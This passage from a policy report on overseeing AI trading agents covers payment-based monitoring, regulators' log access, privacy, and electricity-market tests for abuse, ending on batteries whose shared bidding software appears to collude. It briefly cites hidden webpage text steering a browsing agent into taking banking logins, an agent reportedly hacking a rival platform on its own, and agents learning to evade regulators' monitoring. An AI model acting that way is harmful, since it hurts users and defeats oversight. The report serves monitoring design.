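The duties are not yet in force. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules until December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. Even then, the rules may not cover most agents that buy and sell. A system counts as high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. The café owner's shopping agent fits neither description.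 Ren and colleagues note that algorithmic trading is not on the list either.

Six months is also short for a monitor. New York's electricity tariff requires six years, and a monitor that suspected a seasonal pattern would need at least two years of data to see it repeat.

### Payments as an observation point

In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, an article on a blog for Bank of England staff, Denton proposes watching agents through the payment system. The views are Denton's own. Denton argues that money makes agents more capable, because an agent with a budget can hire people, rent computers and buy advertising. Payments are also easy to measure, and most pass through a small number of banks and card networks. These institutions already see and block transactions under the rules on money laundering and sanctions, which work even though they don't catch everything.

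Denton suggests that agents' accounts could require registration, carry spending caps and trigger alerts when activity looks unusual. In an emergency, the authorities could cut an agent off. Regulators could also relax these controls if agents turned out to be less dangerous than feared.

One objection is that agents could avoid monitoring by using cryptocurrency. Denton replies that most useful goods and labor still cost ordinary money, so an agent would have to convert its cryptocurrency at an exchange, where someone could watch. This is persuasive for an agent that needs to pay a landlord or a cloud company, but weaker for agents that earn and spend cryptocurrency among themselves without ever converting it. Denton accepts that decentralized finance may need other solutions.

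Harm that involves no payment is a bigger problem. Srikumar and Nguyen describe an internal Meta agent that exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours in March 2026, and hidden text on a webpage that directed a browsing agent to a user's banking site to extract the login details. Reed and colleagues cite a newspaper report from July that an OpenAI agent had hacked a rival platform by itself. None of these acts required the agent to buy anything, so Denton's claim that agents without financial access cannot act at a meaningful scale looks too strong.

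Even when agents pay, payment records show little about whether prices are fair, because refused offers and bargaining don't pass through the payment network. The records are more useful for finding agents that pay known criminals and for stopping an agent that needs money for its next step.

### Whether anyone has standing access

As of December 2026, no outside body appears to have standing access to the logs of deployed agents. Access for a single evaluation usually covers a chosen system for a set period, with questions agreed in advance. Standing access would let a monitor examine the logs on any day, choose its own questions and search old records, as electricity market monitors can.

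The legal literature treats such access as something still to be built. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU's existing mechanisms provide only intermittent oversight, which does not equip regulators to watch agents or intervene in what they do. Reed and colleagues discuss monitoring by the regulator as a possible remedy, but warn that agents may learn to get around it. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the companies deploying agents do not yet have mature systems for monitoring them at scale, so even a monitor with full legal access might find few logs to read.

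### Privacy and trade secrets

Chan and colleagues also set out the main objection to their measures. If people delegate much of their lives to agents, information about the agents is nearly the same as information about the people. The log of the café owner's agent might include her debts, her suppliers and a message to her doctor. Agents could be easier to watch than people because so much of what they do passes through a few companies, and governments or those companies could abuse that.

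Businesses worry instead about exposing commercial secrets. A shop's instructions to its pricing agent may contain its costs and the lowest price it would accept, and a developer's logs may show competitors how its product works. Reed and colleagues identify a less respectable motive, which is that careful monitoring produces evidence that can make a company liable, whereas a company that monitors minimally can plead ignorance. Some companies that appeal to trade secrecy may really be trying to avoid that evidence.

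Electricity markets protect confidential information by masking names, delaying publication and letting the monitor see raw data that it is not allowed to publish. Some of these methods would help more than others with AI agents.

Masking identities is harder for agents than for electricity offers, because an offer is a few numbers, whereas a log full of emails can identify someone even after the names are removed. Each agent would also need the same code in every record, or the monitor could not match the marketplace's record with the payment. Chan and colleagues suggest varying the level of detail, so a monitor might work mainly from statistics or records without names and obtain identifiable records only for a compelling reason. They point to the US derivatives regulator, which collects identifying information on traders above a certain size to add up their positions across brokers. A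 similar threshold could exempt the café owner and still cover a retailer with thousands of agents.

Delaying disclosure protects a pricing strategy, which soon goes out of date, but not a message to a doctor, which is just as private a year later.

With on-site access, the monitor's staff would work on the developer's systems and take away only their findings, so there would be no second copy of the logs to steal. This is probably the best way to protect trade secrets, and it resembles how monitors work inside a market operator. It does less to protect privacy, because the staff would still read the messages. The developer would also control which data the monitor could search.

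Some of the new protocols, however, limit what a monitor could see. Verifiable Intent shares with each party only the minimum it needs, as Fourez explains. That is good for the café owner, but it splits up the record by design. For a monitor to see the whole purchase, the protocol would have to give it access rights that no party to the sale has.

### How these records compare with the market operator's database

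The table compares each set of records with what an electricity monitor can read. The entries are inferences from the electricity rules and the agent protocols.

| Records | Does trading require them? | Both sides of the deal? | Rejected offers? | Common format? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market operator's database | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer's logs | No, storage is often optional | Only if both agents run on its models | Those the agent saw or made | Partly |
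| Deployer's records | Only the permissions | No | Rarely | No |
| Marketplace's records | Yes, on that site | Yes | Those made on the site | Within the site |
| Payment network's records | Yes, if the payment uses that network | Identities and amount only | No | Yes |

The marketplace's records come closest, although they cover only one site. The deployer's records would be the hardest to use routinely, because a monitor would have to approach every café owner separately, and many would have kept only a receipt.

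Developers' logs contain information that no electricity database has, such as a seller's instructions to its agent and the text the agent read before it chose a price. A monitor might best use these logs the way electricity monitors use fuel invoices. It could screen the marketplace's records for odd-looking transactions and ask the developer for only the logs behind those transactions. This would expose much less private information than a continuous feed of every log. But it would work only if the developer had kept the logs and the monitor could tell from the marketplace's records which developer to ask.

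## How market monitors test for abnormal conduct

A monitor with complete access to a market's records still has to pick out the few offers that deserve attention. US electricity markets rely mainly on three tests for this:

- The three pivotal supplier test checks whether enough suppliers are competing.
- The conduct test compares a plant's offer with its reference level.
- The impact test measures how much a high offer raised the market price.

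All three tests are formulas with published limits, so software can apply them before a high offer sets the price. Regions combine them differently. PJM uses the three pivotal supplier test, and a seller that fails it may have to run at an offer based on its costs. New England applies a looser check on the number of suppliers, then tests conduct and impact.

### The three pivotal supplier test

A supplier is pivotal if the market cannot meet demand without it. PJM's test is stricter, because it removes three suppliers at once: the one under test and the two largest others. Bowring and Josyula (2015), in *Overview of Three Pivotal Supplier Test*, slides from PJM's monitor, list the terms of the formula:

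score = (total supply − S1 − S2 − Sj) ÷ demand

S1 and S2 are the amounts available from the two largest suppliers, and Sj is the amount available from the supplier under test. A supplier fails if its score is 1 or lower, which means the remaining suppliers have no more than enough to meet demand.

Suppose six suppliers can provide 400, 300, 200, 150, 100 and 50 MW, a total of 1,200 MW, and demand is 700 MW. To test the 200 MW supplier, the software subtracts 400, 300 and 200 from 1,200. That leaves 300 MW, which is divided by the 700 MW of demand to give a score of 0.43.

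| Supplier under test | Supply removed | Supply left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400, 300 or 200 MW | 900 MW | 300 MW | 0.43 |
| 150 MW | 850 MW | 350 MW | 0.50 |
| 100 MW | 800 MW | 400 MW | 0.57 |
| 50 MW | 750 MW | 450 MW | 0.64 |

All six fail, although supply exceeds demand by 500 MW. Now suppose that demand stays the same but twelve companies own the 1,200 MW, with 100 MW each. Removing any three leaves 900 MW, so every company scores 1.29 and passes. If demand then rose to 900 MW, all twelve would fail.

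In PJM's energy market, the test covers one congested line at a time. Demand is the number of megawatts the operator needs to take off the line, and supply is the number that plants could still take off it. A plant that has to produce 100 MW more to reduce the flow on the line by 30 MW counts as 30 MW of supply. Plants with too little effect on the line do not count. Many of these small markets have only a few suppliers, and a market with three or fewer always fails because subtracting their supply leaves nothing.

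Failing the test only makes a cost-based offer available to the operator and is not an offense. PJM (2024) explained to FERC that a plant normally has one eligible schedule, usually its market-based one. If its owner fails, the market-based and cost-based schedules are both eligible, and the software chooses between them by considering operating limits as well as price. PJM (2026) told FERC that from May 26, 2026, it would use only cost-based offers for plants that it schedules in advance. The rule in PJM (2023) caps the plant's offer, but the plant is still paid the market price at its location.

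Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) rated the structure of PJM's local markets "not competitive" but the behavior of participants "competitive". The monitor also judged the market results competitive, even though the average real-time price rose by 50% in 2025, from $33.74 to $50.73 per megawatt-hour.

New England's test removes only one supplier. ISO-NE's *Market Monitoring, Reporting and Market Power Mitigation* (2025), part of the tariff of New England's market operator, defines a company as pivotal if its offers add up to more than the market's spare supply. The six-supplier market has 500 MW to spare (assuming that the 700 MW of demand includes reserves), so even the 400 MW company passes, although all six suppliers fail PJM's test. If demand rose to 850 MW, spare supply would fall to 350 MW and only the 400 MW company would fail New England's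 test.

### Reference levels and the conduct test

New England's monitor has three ways of estimating a plant's reference level, and it normally uses the first one for which it has enough data:

1. It takes the plant's own accepted offers over the previous 90 days, from days when the plant ran because it was cheap enough, and uses the mean or the median, whichever is lower.
2. It averages the market price at the plant's location during the cheapest quarter of the hours in which the plant ran over the same period.
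3. It estimates the plant's costs.

The monitor adjusts the two historical methods for changes in fuel prices. Using the lower of the mean and the median makes it harder for an owner to raise its own benchmark. If an owner had 80 accepted offers at $40 and then had ten more accepted at $130, the mean would rise to $50, but the median would stay at $40.

The cost estimate replaces the historical ones if it is higher, if the owner asks for it, or if the offer exceeds $1,000. ISO-NE's formula is:

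cost = (fuel burned per megawatt-hour × fuel price) + (emissions × allowance price) + variable operation and maintenance + opportunity costs

A gas plant might burn 9 MMBtu for each megawatt-hour, with gas at $4 per MMBtu and maintenance at $4 per megawatt-hour. If it has no emissions or opportunity costs, its reference level is 9 × $4 + $4 = $40 per megawatt-hour. An engineer can measure how much gas a plant burns, and gas has a published price, so the monitor can check most of this figure without trusting the owner.

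Opportunity costs are harder to check. A hydroelectric plant pays nothing for water, but water it uses this morning will not be available for the evening peak, when power may sell for $90, so its owner may reasonably ask for nearly $90 in the morning. The monitor then has to judge a forecast of the evening price as well as the morning's costs.

An offer fails New England's general conduct test if it exceeds the reference level by more than 300% or $100 per megawatt-hour, whichever is lower. For the $40 plant, 300% would be $120, so the $100 limit applies and any offer over $140 fails. The 300% limit applies to cheaper plants. With a reference level of $20, it is $60, so any offer over $80 fails. NYISO uses the same two limits in New York.

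Both markets exempt offers below $25. Without the exemption, a wind farm with a reference level of $1 would fail the test if it asked for $5, though hardly anyone would be worse off.

New England tightens the limits where an owner is likely to have more power over the price:

| Situation | Allowed above reference level | Highest offer for the $40 plant | Allowed effect on market price |
|---|---|---|---|
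| Owner is pivotal in the region | 300% or $100, whichever is lower | $140 | 200% or $100, whichever is lower |
| Plant is in a congested area | 50% or $25, whichever is lower | $60 | 50% or $25, whichever is lower |
| Operator manually orders the plant to produce more | 10% | $44 | No impact test |

The reference level has to keep up with fuel prices. If gas jumped overnight from $4 to $16, the plant's cost would rise to $148, and an honest offer at cost would fail a test that still used $40. An owner that expects to pay more for gas can submit its own fuel price before the deadline, but the monitor uses its own estimate if that is lower. The owner then has five business days to support its figure with an invoice, a supplier's quote or a published price. If it fails to support the figure and had market power at the time, it loses the right to submit fuel prices for two months, or for six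 after a repeat.

### The impact test

An offer far above cost does little harm if other plants can supply the same power at almost the same price, because then only the owner of the expensive plant loses. New England therefore calculates the real-time price twice before it changes an offer, once with every offer as submitted and once with the offers that failed the conduct test replaced by their reference levels. The difference between the two prices is the impact.

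Suppose the $150 offer sets the market price at $150. In the rerun, the software enters the plant at $40. What happens next depends on the other plants:

- If the operator still needs a plant that asks $85, the price falls to $85. The high offer raised the price by $65. The limit is the lower of $100 and 200% of $85, which is $170, so the offer passes and buyers pay $150.
- If the most expensive plant still needed asks $45, the price falls to $45. The high offer raised the price by $105. Now 200% is only $90, so the offer fails. The software replaces the $150 with $40, and every winning seller, including the plant's owner, receives $45.

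In the $85 case, buyers who together use 1,000 MW pay an extra $65,000 in that hour, and nobody intervenes. The designers accept this deliberately. Under ISO-NE's tariff, the measures should interfere as little as possible with competitive prices and apply only to conduct that crosses well-defined limits.

The rerun replaces all failing offers together. If two owners each ask $150, the software measures their combined effect, even if either offer alone would have had little effect. The monitor does not need to know whether the owners agreed on anything or why both offers were high.

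For congested areas in the day-ahead market, New England measures impact as the gap between the price at the plant and the price at the region's main trading hub. This shortcut is quicker than a second run, but it attributes the whole gap to the high offer, even though a full transmission line would have caused some of it anyway.

### Power that a company never offers

The conduct test compares an offer with the reference level, so it can't be applied to a plant that a company leaves out of the auction.

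ISO-NE has separate thresholds for withheld capacity. Its monitor looks into a case if a company withholds more than 10% of a plant's capacity or 100 MW, whichever is lower. For a company with several plants, the threshold is 5% of their combined capacity or 200 MW, whichever is lower. These thresholds do not apply in congested areas, where even a few megawatts can matter. The producer in Addepalli's example, which withheld 20 MW out of 100, would have been well over the threshold.

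Most missing power has an innocent cause, such as a breakdown or repairs. The monitor leaves out scheduled maintenance and genuine breakdowns, but it may have to verify that a breakdown happened, which takes longer than checking a price. It asks the owner for an explanation and, if the answer is unsatisfactory, estimates the effect on the price.

Some plant owners have a use for their power outside the market. FERC reports that Stronghold Digital Mining and a related company held back part of a plant's capacity in PJM to run their own cryptocurrency mining. After the monitor referred the case, they admitted the violation, paid a penalty of $741,365 and gave up $678,635. In another PJM case, GenOn failed to offer the available capacity of eight generating units, and paid $390,000 plus $172,306 in gains. Both violations concerned capacity the companies didn't offer, so any offers they did make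 could have been reasonable.

### Trades that lose money to benefit another position

A company can also move a price without overpricing or withholding its offers, and profit from another position. Suppose a trader owns a financial transmission right that pays the day-ahead price difference between two towns on 200 MW. The trader places virtual bids to buy 50 MW in the more expensive town, which raises the day-ahead price there from $40 to $46. The trader then sells the 50 MW back at the real-time price of $40 and loses $300 an hour. But the price difference is now $6 wider, so the transmission right pays an extra $1,200 an hour, for a net gain of $900.

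None of the three tests would catch this. A $46 bid is ordinary, and the trader owns no plant with a reference level.

New England has two rules aimed at this kind of trade. Under the first, the monitor calculates (real-time price ÷ day-ahead price) − 1 for each location. If the average over four weeks is more than 10% in either direction and a trader's bids contributed to the gap, the monitor can bar the trader from virtual trades at that location for six months. In the example, $40 ÷ $46 − 1 is −13%, which is outside the limit. The second rule caps what a holder can collect on a transmission right if the holder made virtual trades near either end of it and the price difference between the ends was larger in the day-ahead market than in real time. Neither rule requires proof that the trader intended to move the price.

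A charge of manipulation requires proof of intent, which investigators often cannot supply. In its 2025 enforcement report, FERC describes a company that may have placed a large volume of virtual trades to lower day-ahead prices, which helped a large financial position it held. Investigators took sworn testimony and analyzed the data extensively, then closed the case because a violation would have been difficult to prove. In another case, a utility's virtual bids lost money while another of its positions gained, and documents supported the utility's explanation that it was hedging (limiting its risk). Hedging produces the same pattern in the data, with a loss on one position offsetting a gain on another. In a third case, a monitor suspected a transmission owner of understating how much its lines could carry in order to profit on congestion rights, but investigators again found insufficient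 evidence of intent.

### JPMorgan in California

In the best-known scheme found by a market monitor, a trading subsidiary of JPMorgan made offers that were too low. The subsidiary had acquired the right to sell the output of several old gas plants in Southern California. The plants were inefficient, and their costs usually exceeded the market price. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) explains how the company made them profitable.

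The scheme exploited make-whole payments. When CAISO schedules a plant and the market price is below the owner's bid, CAISO pays the difference. If the bid is $50 and the market price is $30, CAISO adds $20. This is reasonable when the grid needs the plant, because the owner could otherwise lose money by following instructions.

From September 2010, JPMorgan's main strategy at two units in Huntington Beach worked like this:

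1. A plant cannot run below a certain minimum output, and its owner states one price for all the power up to that level. CAISO's rules allowed up to twice the estimated cost. JPMorgan asked for about $90 per megawatt-hour, when day-ahead prices averaged $30 to $35.
2. For power above the minimum, JPMorgan bid −$30, the lowest price the rules allowed. It was offering to pay CAISO to take the power.
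3. CAISO's software considered the whole package. The minimum output at one unit was 91 megawatt-hours, priced at $8,199. If the unit could add 130 megawatt-hours at −$30, the total would fall to $4,299 for 221 megawatt-hours, or about $19 each. (The 130 is an assumed figure.) The plant looked cheap, so the software scheduled it.
4. The next day, in the real-time market, JPMorgan bid slightly above the market price. The software cut the plant back to its minimum and bought the rest of the power elsewhere.
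5. CAISO then owed JPMorgan the full $90 for the minimum output, on top of market revenue for the same power.

On September 22, 2010, one of the units earned $71,962 in the market and spent $106,567 on fuel and operations, a loss of $34,605. Make-whole payments of $159,987 turned this into a profit of $125,382. Over about seven months, the two units lost $7.6 million at market prices and made $27 million after make-whole payments. In October 2010, staff presented executives with projected profits of $1.5 billion to $2 billion by 2018 if the strategy worked at every one of the company's California plants.

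The conduct and impact tests screen for high offers that raise the market price. Here, the $90 was within CAISO's limit, and a bid of −$30 is below any plausible reference level. If anything, such bids push the day-ahead price down. The clearest sign of abnormal conduct was that plants which had seldom run before September were suddenly running often and earning most of their money from payments outside the market.

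A CAISO statement, republished by Electricity Forum as *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers*, dates the discovery to January 2011. By the end of December, the two units had already collected $24 million in make-whole payments. CAISO had reason to praise its own monitoring, but FERC's order also records that FERC began investigating after several referrals from the monitors in California and the Midwest.

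The monitor's questions were as useful as its data. In calls in March and April 2011, it asked why JPMorgan submitted negative bids instead of accepting any price, which would also have gotten the plants scheduled. JPMorgan's staff answered that accepting any price could leave them with too little income. They did not mention that doing so would have disqualified the plants from make-whole payments. The monitor also asked for the spreadsheets the company used to assess the plants' profits. In June it received accounting reports that the team behind the bids did not use. The trading desk's daily estimates arrived only in October, and CAISO charged JPMorgan $486,000 for the delay.

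CAISO meanwhile asked FERC to change the payment rules, and JPMorgan moved on to other strategies. FERC counted 12 in all, 10 of which began after its investigation started. In one, the company bid −$30 for the last hours of a day and then $999 for the two hours after midnight. A large plant cannot stop instantly, so the software had to keep it running while it slowed down, and CAISO paid $999 for power worth about $12. FERC approved five urgent rule changes in 2011 and 2012 to stop such practices.

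A simple limit would have caught at least one of the 12 strategies. In the Midwest, JPMorgan raised a plant's minimum running time from four hours to 20 after learning that the plant would be running late on the previous evening. Staff at the Midcontinent ISO intervened manually; otherwise, JPMorgan would have received about $2.5 million for power that cost it $123,000 in gas. New England's tariff limits minimum running times to two hours above a reference level. The other strategies combined bids that were each permitted, and nobody could have written limits for all of them in advance.

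FERC relied instead on its general rule against manipulation, which covers any intentional scheme that deceives others in connection with a sale of power. It argued that the bids "falsely appeared economic" to the software, and that "no list of prohibited activities could be all-inclusive". JPMorgan settled in July 2013 for $410 million, which included a $285 million penalty and $125 million in profits. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules. Because of the settlement, no court ruled in the case on whether bids that follow the tariff can deceive a computer program.

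A broad rule leaves companies less certain about what is allowed. A trader who finds a generous payment rule may not know whether exploiting it is clever bidding or fraud. But a list of specific bans would have let JPMorgan keep the profits it made from each strategy before someone discovered it and changed the rule.

### A wind farm's inflated offers

Suspicious offers can also be honest errors. FERC's 2025 report describes a wind farm in an area with more power than its transmission lines could export. The owner had submitted inflated offers, and a monitor suspected the owner of withholding cheap power to help its other assets.

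The theory made sense. Wind farms have no fuel costs, so a high offer is hard to justify. In an area with surplus power, local prices are usually low, and removing some of the wind power could raise them for any other plants the owner had there.

FERC's investigators reviewed the company's documents and data and took sworn testimony from its employees. They concluded that the offers were a mistake and not part of a scheme, and closed the case.

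The monitor was right that the offers were too high but wrong about why. With a conduct test, a monitor can correct high offers in the same way whether they came from a typing error or a deliberate attempt to raise prices, without accusing anyone. To accuse a company of manipulation, the monitor also has to explain why the company made the offers.

### Criticisms of the tests

One objection to the three pivotal supplier test is that it assumes three companies will act together, with no evidence that they do. In the example with six suppliers, the market could easily do without the 50 MW company, which fails only because the test also removes 700 MW of other companies' power. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Upholds PJM Supplier Test Decision but Requests Modifications* (2009), FERC rejected several complaints calling for an end to the test in February 2009, but told PJM to reform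 the measures it applied to suppliers that fail.

Bowring and Josyula reply that the test reduced intervention, because PJM had previously always capped offers in local markets. Now a failed test leads to a cost-based offer only if the plant's own offer is higher than its cost and the operator uses the plant to relieve the congested line. They also argue that missing real market power costs buyers a lot, while a false alarm does no harm, because competition would have pushed the seller's offer down to cost anyway.

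That argument depends on an accurate cost estimate. If a plant costs $60 per megawatt-hour to run but the monitor estimates $40, the operator may run it when the price is $50, and the owner loses $10 on every megawatt-hour. New England allows owners to ask for additional payment after a cap, which suggests that caps sometimes do harm. False alarms are probably cheap for an ordinary gas plant and expensive for a hydroelectric plant, because a hydroelectric plant's costs depend on a forecast.

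Economists also object that counting megawatts ignores whether a company would gain from a higher price. Suppose the 400 MW supplier has already sold all its output for the year at a fixed $50. If the market price rises to $150, it earns nothing extra, and if it withholds power, it has to buy the shortfall at $150 to fulfill its contracts. A pivotal supplier test treats this company like one that has sold nothing in advance. The best defense of the test is that contracts expire and companies can sign new ones at any time, while the operator needs an answer before the next dispatch.

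Capping offers at running costs could also discourage investment by making it harder for owners to recover the cost of building a plant. A capped plant still receives the market price, and many plants also earn capacity payments, which limits the harm. The harm would be greater in a market where caps often hold down the market price during shortages.

Critics make the opposite complaint about the conduct and impact tests, that they let too much through. The owner of the $40 plant can ask $139 all year without failing New England's general test. Publishing the limits makes this easier. ISO-NE's monitor can partly address the problem by asking FERC for permission to act against abuses that stay below the limits, or by proposing new rules. Both take much longer than an automatic test.

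CAISO compared the two approaches and found advantages and drawbacks in each. It concluded that the risk of intervening too much or too little depends on the thresholds and how the operator designs the tests. It also found that exercising market power would be very difficult if enough competitively priced supply remained after the three largest suppliers withdrew. Passing the strict test is therefore good evidence of competition, but failing it is much weaker evidence of a lack of competition.

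In New England's newer market for reserves, the allowed price rise depends on the gap between each seller's benchmark and the highest offer it may make. That gap can be tiny when benchmarks are low. If every seller has a benchmark of $1 and may ask up to $2, a price rise of just over $1.50 is enough for the software to replace offers. After observing what it called unintended outcomes, ISO-NE proposed a minimum of $3, in line with a recommendation from its external monitor.

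## Bidding algorithms in monitored electricity markets

Market monitors already deal with autonomous software. Owners of large batteries let programs write and revise their bids, and competing owners often buy the program from the same vendor. The main worry is that these programs could jointly keep prices high, whether or not anyone planned it.

### Why batteries bid through software

A battery makes money by charging when power is cheap and selling when it is expensive. In Australia's National Electricity Market, which covers the east and south of the country, this usually means storing solar power at midday and selling it in the evening. The market holds an auction every five minutes, or 288 a day. The battery's owner fixes ten prices by 12:30 p.m. the day before, and can then move megawatts between them until just before each auction, as long as it gives a reason. The owner can also earn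 money by keeping capacity ready to correct small imbalances on the grid, but it can't sell that capacity as energy at the same time.

Nobody could redo this calculation by hand every five minutes, so software does it. The owner enters its contracts, its risk tolerance and limits on how heavily the battery can be used, and the program forecasts prices and submits bids. The owner remains responsible for the bids, but Eschenbaum (2026) argues in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* that owners rarely override the software because the bids are so complex. These programs are AI agents, though narrow ones that can't shop or hold a conversation.

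Eschenbaum identified the bidding software used by 42 of 52 Australian batteries, drawing on sources such as vendors' investor documents and owners' public statements. Eleven providers served them, including some owners' in-house teams. Two commercial products, Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic, ran about two-thirds of the capacity. Some regions depended heavily on one of the two, with Fluence at 63% in New South Wales and Tesla at 59% in Queensland. Other plants use algorithms too. By 2024 the Australian Energy Market Commission, which makes the market's rules, considered algorithmic bidding pervasive across the market.

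### Rival batteries on the same software

Batteries that use the same vendor's bidding software tend to revise their bids at the same times. Eschenbaum measured this correlation for pairs of batteries in the same region. For pairs on the same software, it rose from 0.22 to 0.35 after July 2025, when the market operator began publishing how much energy each region's batteries held. For pairs on different software, it stayed below 0.05.

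This is not evidence of collusion, because if a vendor's forecast shows a shortage at 7 p.m., each of its clients should save energy for then, even if it cares only about its own profit. To test whether the software also took rivals' profits into account, Eschenbaum looked for money that owners could have made but didn't.

Suppose the evening price is $100 per megawatt-hour and an owner is selling 50 MW. It has offered another 20 MW at slightly more than $100, so the operator doesn't take it. The owner expects to earn $60 per megawatt-hour by selling that energy later. If it lowered its offer slightly, it would sell the 20 MW now and the price would fall to $98. Over an hour, the owner would gain 20 × ($98 − $60) = $760 on the new sales and lose 50 × $2 = $100 on the old ones, so it is passing up $660.

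Now suppose that other companies' batteries on the same software are selling 400 MW. The lower price would cost them 400 × $2 = $800. A program that maximized the combined profit of all its clients would therefore hold back the 20 MW. The owner's restraint makes sense only if

own gain + λ × (change in other clients' profit) ≤ 0

where λ is the weight the bids put on the other clients' profit. Here, $660 − λ × $800 has to be zero or less, so λ must be at least 0.83. A λ of 0 means that each owner looks after itself, and a λ of 1 means that a rival's dollar counts as much as the owner's.

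Eschenbaum estimated λ from real bids made between April 2025 and February 2026:

1. A model estimated what each battery's stored energy would be worth later in the day.
2. Eschenbaum took capacity that a battery had offered just above the market price and moved 10%, 25% or 50% of the relevant offer down to that price.
3. An open-source copy of the operator's software reran the auction with the changed bid. In a check against actual prices, its typical error was five cents.
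4. Eschenbaum compared the change in the owner's profit with the change for other clients of the same vendor, and found the λ that best explained the profits owners had passed up.

The test covered 49,481 changed bids from 19 batteries, all between 4 p.m. and 10 p.m. The estimate of λ was close to 1 for both Tesla and Fluence, but only where a vendor's software ran roughly 30% to 70% of the battery capacity offered near the market price. The test showed no effect below 30%, although there was enough data to detect one. A single owner usually dominated above 70%, which left too few rivals to study.

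In the affected intervals, one battery holding back raised the price by an average of $2.70 per megawatt-hour (in Australian dollars). Eschenbaum puts the cost to consumers at about $5.5 million a year, which is small for a national market. That cost could grow, because batteries make up 46% of the 64 gigawatts of projects waiting to connect. The estimate changes only one battery's bid at a time, so it would miss the larger effect of many batteries holding back together.

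### How strong the Australian evidence is

Eschenbaum tested several innocent explanations. The effect was strongest in bids revised in the last 15 minutes before the auction and vanished in those made more than an hour ahead. If owners had passed up the profits because they could not predict the price, it should have been strongest in bids made long before the auction. Eschenbaum also tested whether any group of batteries would have seemed to benefit from the restraint, since all batteries gain from a higher price. None of 500 similarly sized groups of batteries on other vendors' software explained the bids as well as the real group did.

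Hidden costs, such as wear on the battery, are harder to rule out. In most cases they would have to be implausibly large. But for Fluence's batteries at shares of 30% to 40%, an extra $8 per megawatt-hour would be enough, which is within the range of error that Eschenbaum allows for the value of stored energy. Even a λ of 1 explains well under half of the missed profit, by the paper's own measure.

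The study cannot show why the software bid this way, because Eschenbaum saw the bids but not the code. A vendor could have told its program to maximize clients' joint profit, or the pattern could have arisen by accident. A program might learn from past auctions how much its bids move the price. If all its clients bid alike, its estimate for one battery may include the effect of the whole fleet, causing it to hold back too much. A monitor that could inspect the software and its settings might be able to tell whether the pattern was intended.

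### Alberta's hourly list of offers

Companies can also coordinate without a common vendor if they can see each other's offers soon enough to respond. Offers were unusually visible in Alberta, Canada, where the market operator published every offer for an hour about ten minutes after that hour ended, in its Historical Trading Report. The report left out the companies' names, which became public 60 days later. Companies could change their prices up to two hours before an hour began. An offer for the hour starting at 5 a.m. therefore appeared at about 6:10, and rivals could respond to it in their offers for 9 a.m. onward.

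The consultancy CRA (2011) warned Alberta's monitor, the Market Surveillance Administrator (MSA), that data like this could increase the risk of coordination. Two years later, the MSA alleged that large companies were using the report to push up prices. It described ten days on which it believed companies had "tagged" their offers with patterns so that rivals could recognize whose they were. By tagging a high offer, a company could also signal that it would keep its price there, so that others could raise theirs without being undercut.

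*Pricing Patterns in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Brown and Eckert, 2019) describes two companies' pricing patterns. The cents in TransCanada's prices equalled a base number plus a multiple of nine. The base was six on the first day of the month and rose by one each day for a week before starting again. Capital Power made a series of high offers exactly one dollar apart, but only on certain days.

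Economists found considerable evidence that the patterns mattered. *Information and Transparency in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Brown, Eckert and Lin, 2018) showed that rivals could often identify a company's offers with high accuracy. Two large companies changed their own offers after a delay that matched the report's timing, and one responded differently to different rivals, which suggests it knew who they were. TransCanada's pattern stopped in August 2013, the month the MSA went public.

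Brown and Eckert then asked whether the companies had passed up profits, much as Eschenbaum later did for batteries. TransCanada and Capital Power could each have expected to earn more by changing their offers if other companies' offers had stayed the same. Capital Power's missed gain was largest on days when it used its pattern, at up to 18.5% of its average hourly profit, and the cost of starting plants did not explain it. A third company, ATCO, used no pattern, and its offers were consistent with maximizing its own profit.

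However, the economist Frank Wolak found in a 2014 report for the market operator that the large companies' offers were consistent with each maximizing its own profit, though Brown and Eckert point out that he did not look separately at days with tagged offers. People in the industry also suggested to Brown and Eckert that traders might use patterns to find their own offers in the public data, or out of boredom. Even real signaling may not be collusion in the strict sense. A market can have several stable outcomes in which every company is doing the best it can given the others' offers, and the signals may only help companies settle on one with high prices. But companies in such an outcome would not be passing up profits, so the gains missed by the two companies that used patterns count against this explanation of their behavior.

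The market operator took independent advice but still disagreed with the monitor, according to the MSA's *Historical Trading Report* (2014), so the dispute went to the Alberta Utilities Commission. In May 2017, the commission ordered the operator to stop publishing its historical trading report. A majority found that the report had strengthened market power under some conditions and could be used for signaling, but that the evidence did not establish coordination in any specific instance. By then, the MSA had largely dropped the tagging allegation and was arguing that the report helped each company raise prices on its own.

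An early version of the estimate, in *Offer Price Information and the Exercise of Market Power*, supported that argument. Olmstead, Ayres and Lomas, two of whom work for the MSA, compared actual prices from 2010 to 2015 with prices recalculated without the changes that companies made after seeing the report. The actual price averaged $59.06 per megawatt-hour and the recalculated price averaged $56.58, so the changes accounted for 4.2% of the actual price. Brown, Eckert and Lin object to this method because it assumes that companies would have made the same initial offers if they had known they would get no report.

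### What to publish, and when

Hiding the names in Alberta's report did little good because companies could identify themselves by the cents in their offer prices. A delay is harder to get around, since a signal that arrives three months late is useless for setting tonight's price. US operators hide the names and delay publication. Software can read a list of offers as soon as it appears and would find patterns in the last digits much faster than a trader could. Someone designing public records of AI agents' prices or bids should therefore probably also use both measures, and give live data only to the monitor.

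The MSA had proposed a compromise in which the operator would publish only totals for broad price bands. Totals can still affect behavior, as Australia's July 2025 reform shows. After the Australian operator began publishing regional battery levels, batteries missed fewer profitable chances to sell. The share of sampled intervals with a missed gain of more than $1 fell from 21.7% to 8.8%, which suggests that batteries were storing and releasing energy more efficiently. But bids from the same software also began to move together more closely at that time. A regulator may reasonably accept this tradeoff if many vendors compete, and be more reluctant if one vendor runs most of a region's batteries.

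### Learning agents in a simulated market

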